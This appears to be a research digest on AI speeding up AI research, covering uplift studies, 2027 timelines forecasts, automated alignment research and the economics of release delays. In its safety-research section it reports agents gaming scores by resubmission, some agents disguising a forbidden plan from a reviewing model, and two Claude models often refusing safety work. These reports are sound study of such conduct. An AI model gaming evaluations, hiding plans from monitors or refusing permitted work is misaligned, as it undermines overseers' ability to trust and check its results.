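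A randomised pilot gives more direct evidence about individual researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it is presumably larger. But the task could be scored automatically by the program's running time, and many research problems have no automatic score.

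Self-reported gains are harder to interpret. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey by METR (2026), people typically reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

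### Why doubling progress takes so much extra labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress.

Progress comes from better software and from more computing for training. If each normally contributes half, and computing keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software improvements in turn need both labour and experiments. A simple model of this is:

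pace of software progress = labour^a × experiment computing^(1 − a)

Cotra assumes the two inputs matter about equally, so a is 0.5. Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour gain must now be about tenfold, though it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

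Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly got much faster would also give them more chips for experiments. If *a* is 0.55, the value Tadepalli uses, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour when experiment computing stays the same, but only three times the labour when experiment computing doubles. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

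METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a separate input and could still explain it. This objection seems reasonable, though it assumes that Anthropic did scale up computing for its experiments. If the objection is right, cheaper inference alone does less to speed up research, and a government that wanted to slow research could limit computing for experiments.

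### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the project's dates only slightly earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. A company with this level of AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

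They interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent pace of progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
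| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The two earliest dates rely on METR's estimate, so they don't independently confirm it. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4-fold (the square root of two), and these dates would presumably be later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

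In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasts are mainly about research at a few companies, while Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about everyone else. Slow change in organisations is a better reason to expect slow benefits than to expect slow attacks. A better model doesn't make a hospital install its patches any sooner, but a criminal with no old systems to maintain and no managers to persuade can start using it on the day it comes out.

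### Safety problems that come with a score

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended tasks, and safety research includes both kinds.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence on checkable safety research. It covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and built on each other's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

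The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving some agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the results.

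Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher would be paid for eight hours. Beating the best human idea took about $130 of inference on average.

These figures exclude the chips used for training and testing. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, 150 half-hour training runs would add $300. Making inference ten times cheaper would reduce the total from $1,260 to $396. Inference is most of the cost here, so this kind of safety research should keep getting cheaper.

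Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, so this impressive result doesn't show that an agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety training.

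A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, partly because the agents never saw the final test. Cheating would be much harder to catch in research without a test hidden from the agents.

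A cheap agent can also refuse to do safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage such research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do some of the work.

### Safety problems that need judgement

No half-hour experiment can show whether a plan for controlling much more capable models will work, so researchers have to judge which plans are worth trying. So far, models are poor at making that judgment.

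In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model did little better than chance. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

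The test is too small to rank the models, but there is no sign that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on the other pairs, models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question.

The human standard isn't very reliable either. Researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 77% after discussion, but only for pairs with a clear difference in score and researchers who felt strongly confident. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right, but nobody can check this quickly.

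Judgement is a problem for capability research too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of AI research with the work of human researchers. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals lagged most in likelihood of success.

Capability research still has an advantage because feedback is usually easier to get. Researchers can test whether a change made a model better at mathematics by giving it a set of problems. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder safety failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They expect safety to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

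### When part of the safety work cannot be checked

Suppose a developer always gives 20% of its agents' time to safety. Each hour of agent time produces one result. Software can check 80% of the capability results but only half of the safety results, and people have to judge the rest. Each team has enough staff to judge 50% more results than it does now. Then inference gets ten times cheaper, and the developer runs ten times as many agents:

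| Per week | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hours on capability | 800 | 8,000 |
| Agent hours on safety | 200 | 2,000 |
| Usable capability results | 800 | 6,640 |
| Safety results checked by software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safety results judged by people | 100 | 150 |

The developer has kept its promise to spend 20% on safety, and it gets nearly six times as many usable safety results as before. But it now has one human-judged safety result for every 44 capability results, down from one for every eight. If the most serious risks are in the research that needs human judgement, the developer is falling behind on them even though its safety team looks more productive.

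Raising safety's share to 40% would double the number of results that software checks but add none that people judge. To get more of those, the developer would need to hire more safety researchers or find ways for each one to judge more results. It could also write new tests to measure some of the work that people now judge, but Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a model's score on only one test, the gain didn't carry over to others.

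The sizes of these effects are made up. Nobody has measured how much agents speed up safety and capability research at the same company, so the evidence that safety falls behind comes from separate studies of what agents do well. A developer could collect this data by recording how long its safety and capability teams take on comparable projects.

### What a delay costs when the lead is short

If safety research needs more time, a developer can delay its next model. How much it loses by waiting depends partly on how close its rivals are.

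New models now arrive only weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, five to nine weeks later. Two gaps are too few to show a trend, and companies choose what to call a new model. But competition is tight. Willison notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

Fast releases also leave little time to check the results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it, including the hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up), which it revised from 4.2% to 2%. Such mistakes can happen at any pace, so one case doesn't show that haste was the cause.

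If every developer works twice as fast, a rival that was 12 weeks behind can catch up in six. A developer that speeds up alone gets a longer lead, so it can wait longer.

Suppose each week of delay costs a company $50 million in sales, and being overtaken costs another $500 million because some customers leave for good. A six-week delay for safety work would prevent an expected loss of $500 million. The delay is worth it if the company leads its rivals by 12 weeks, because it costs $300 million, but not if the lead is four weeks, because being overtaken raises the cost to $800 million. If the rivals also wait six weeks, nobody gets overtaken, and the cost is at most $300 million.

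*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Race models would not predict this unilateral delay. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

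*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. That is some evidence that a delay can hurt a developer less than it fears, but one day's share price is a poor measure, and investors may have hoped that rivals would slow down too. So far, OpenAI has backed a slower pace without committing to concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

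Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and wants rivals to do the same, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the company favours a legal limit of 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait covers research that expands AI capabilities. If safety teams can use the new model during that time, they get a small head start.

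METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how much progress a developer loses during these waits. If a new model makes research 1.8 times as fast, 14 days with the old one produce about as much as eight days with the new one, a loss of about six days. A developer that waited 60 to 90 days would lose about 27 to 40 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so a 14-day wait is barely enough for one round of tests and leaves almost no time to fix any problems. A 90-day wait would leave much more time, but a developer with a four-week lead would lose that entire lead if its competitors didn't wait too.
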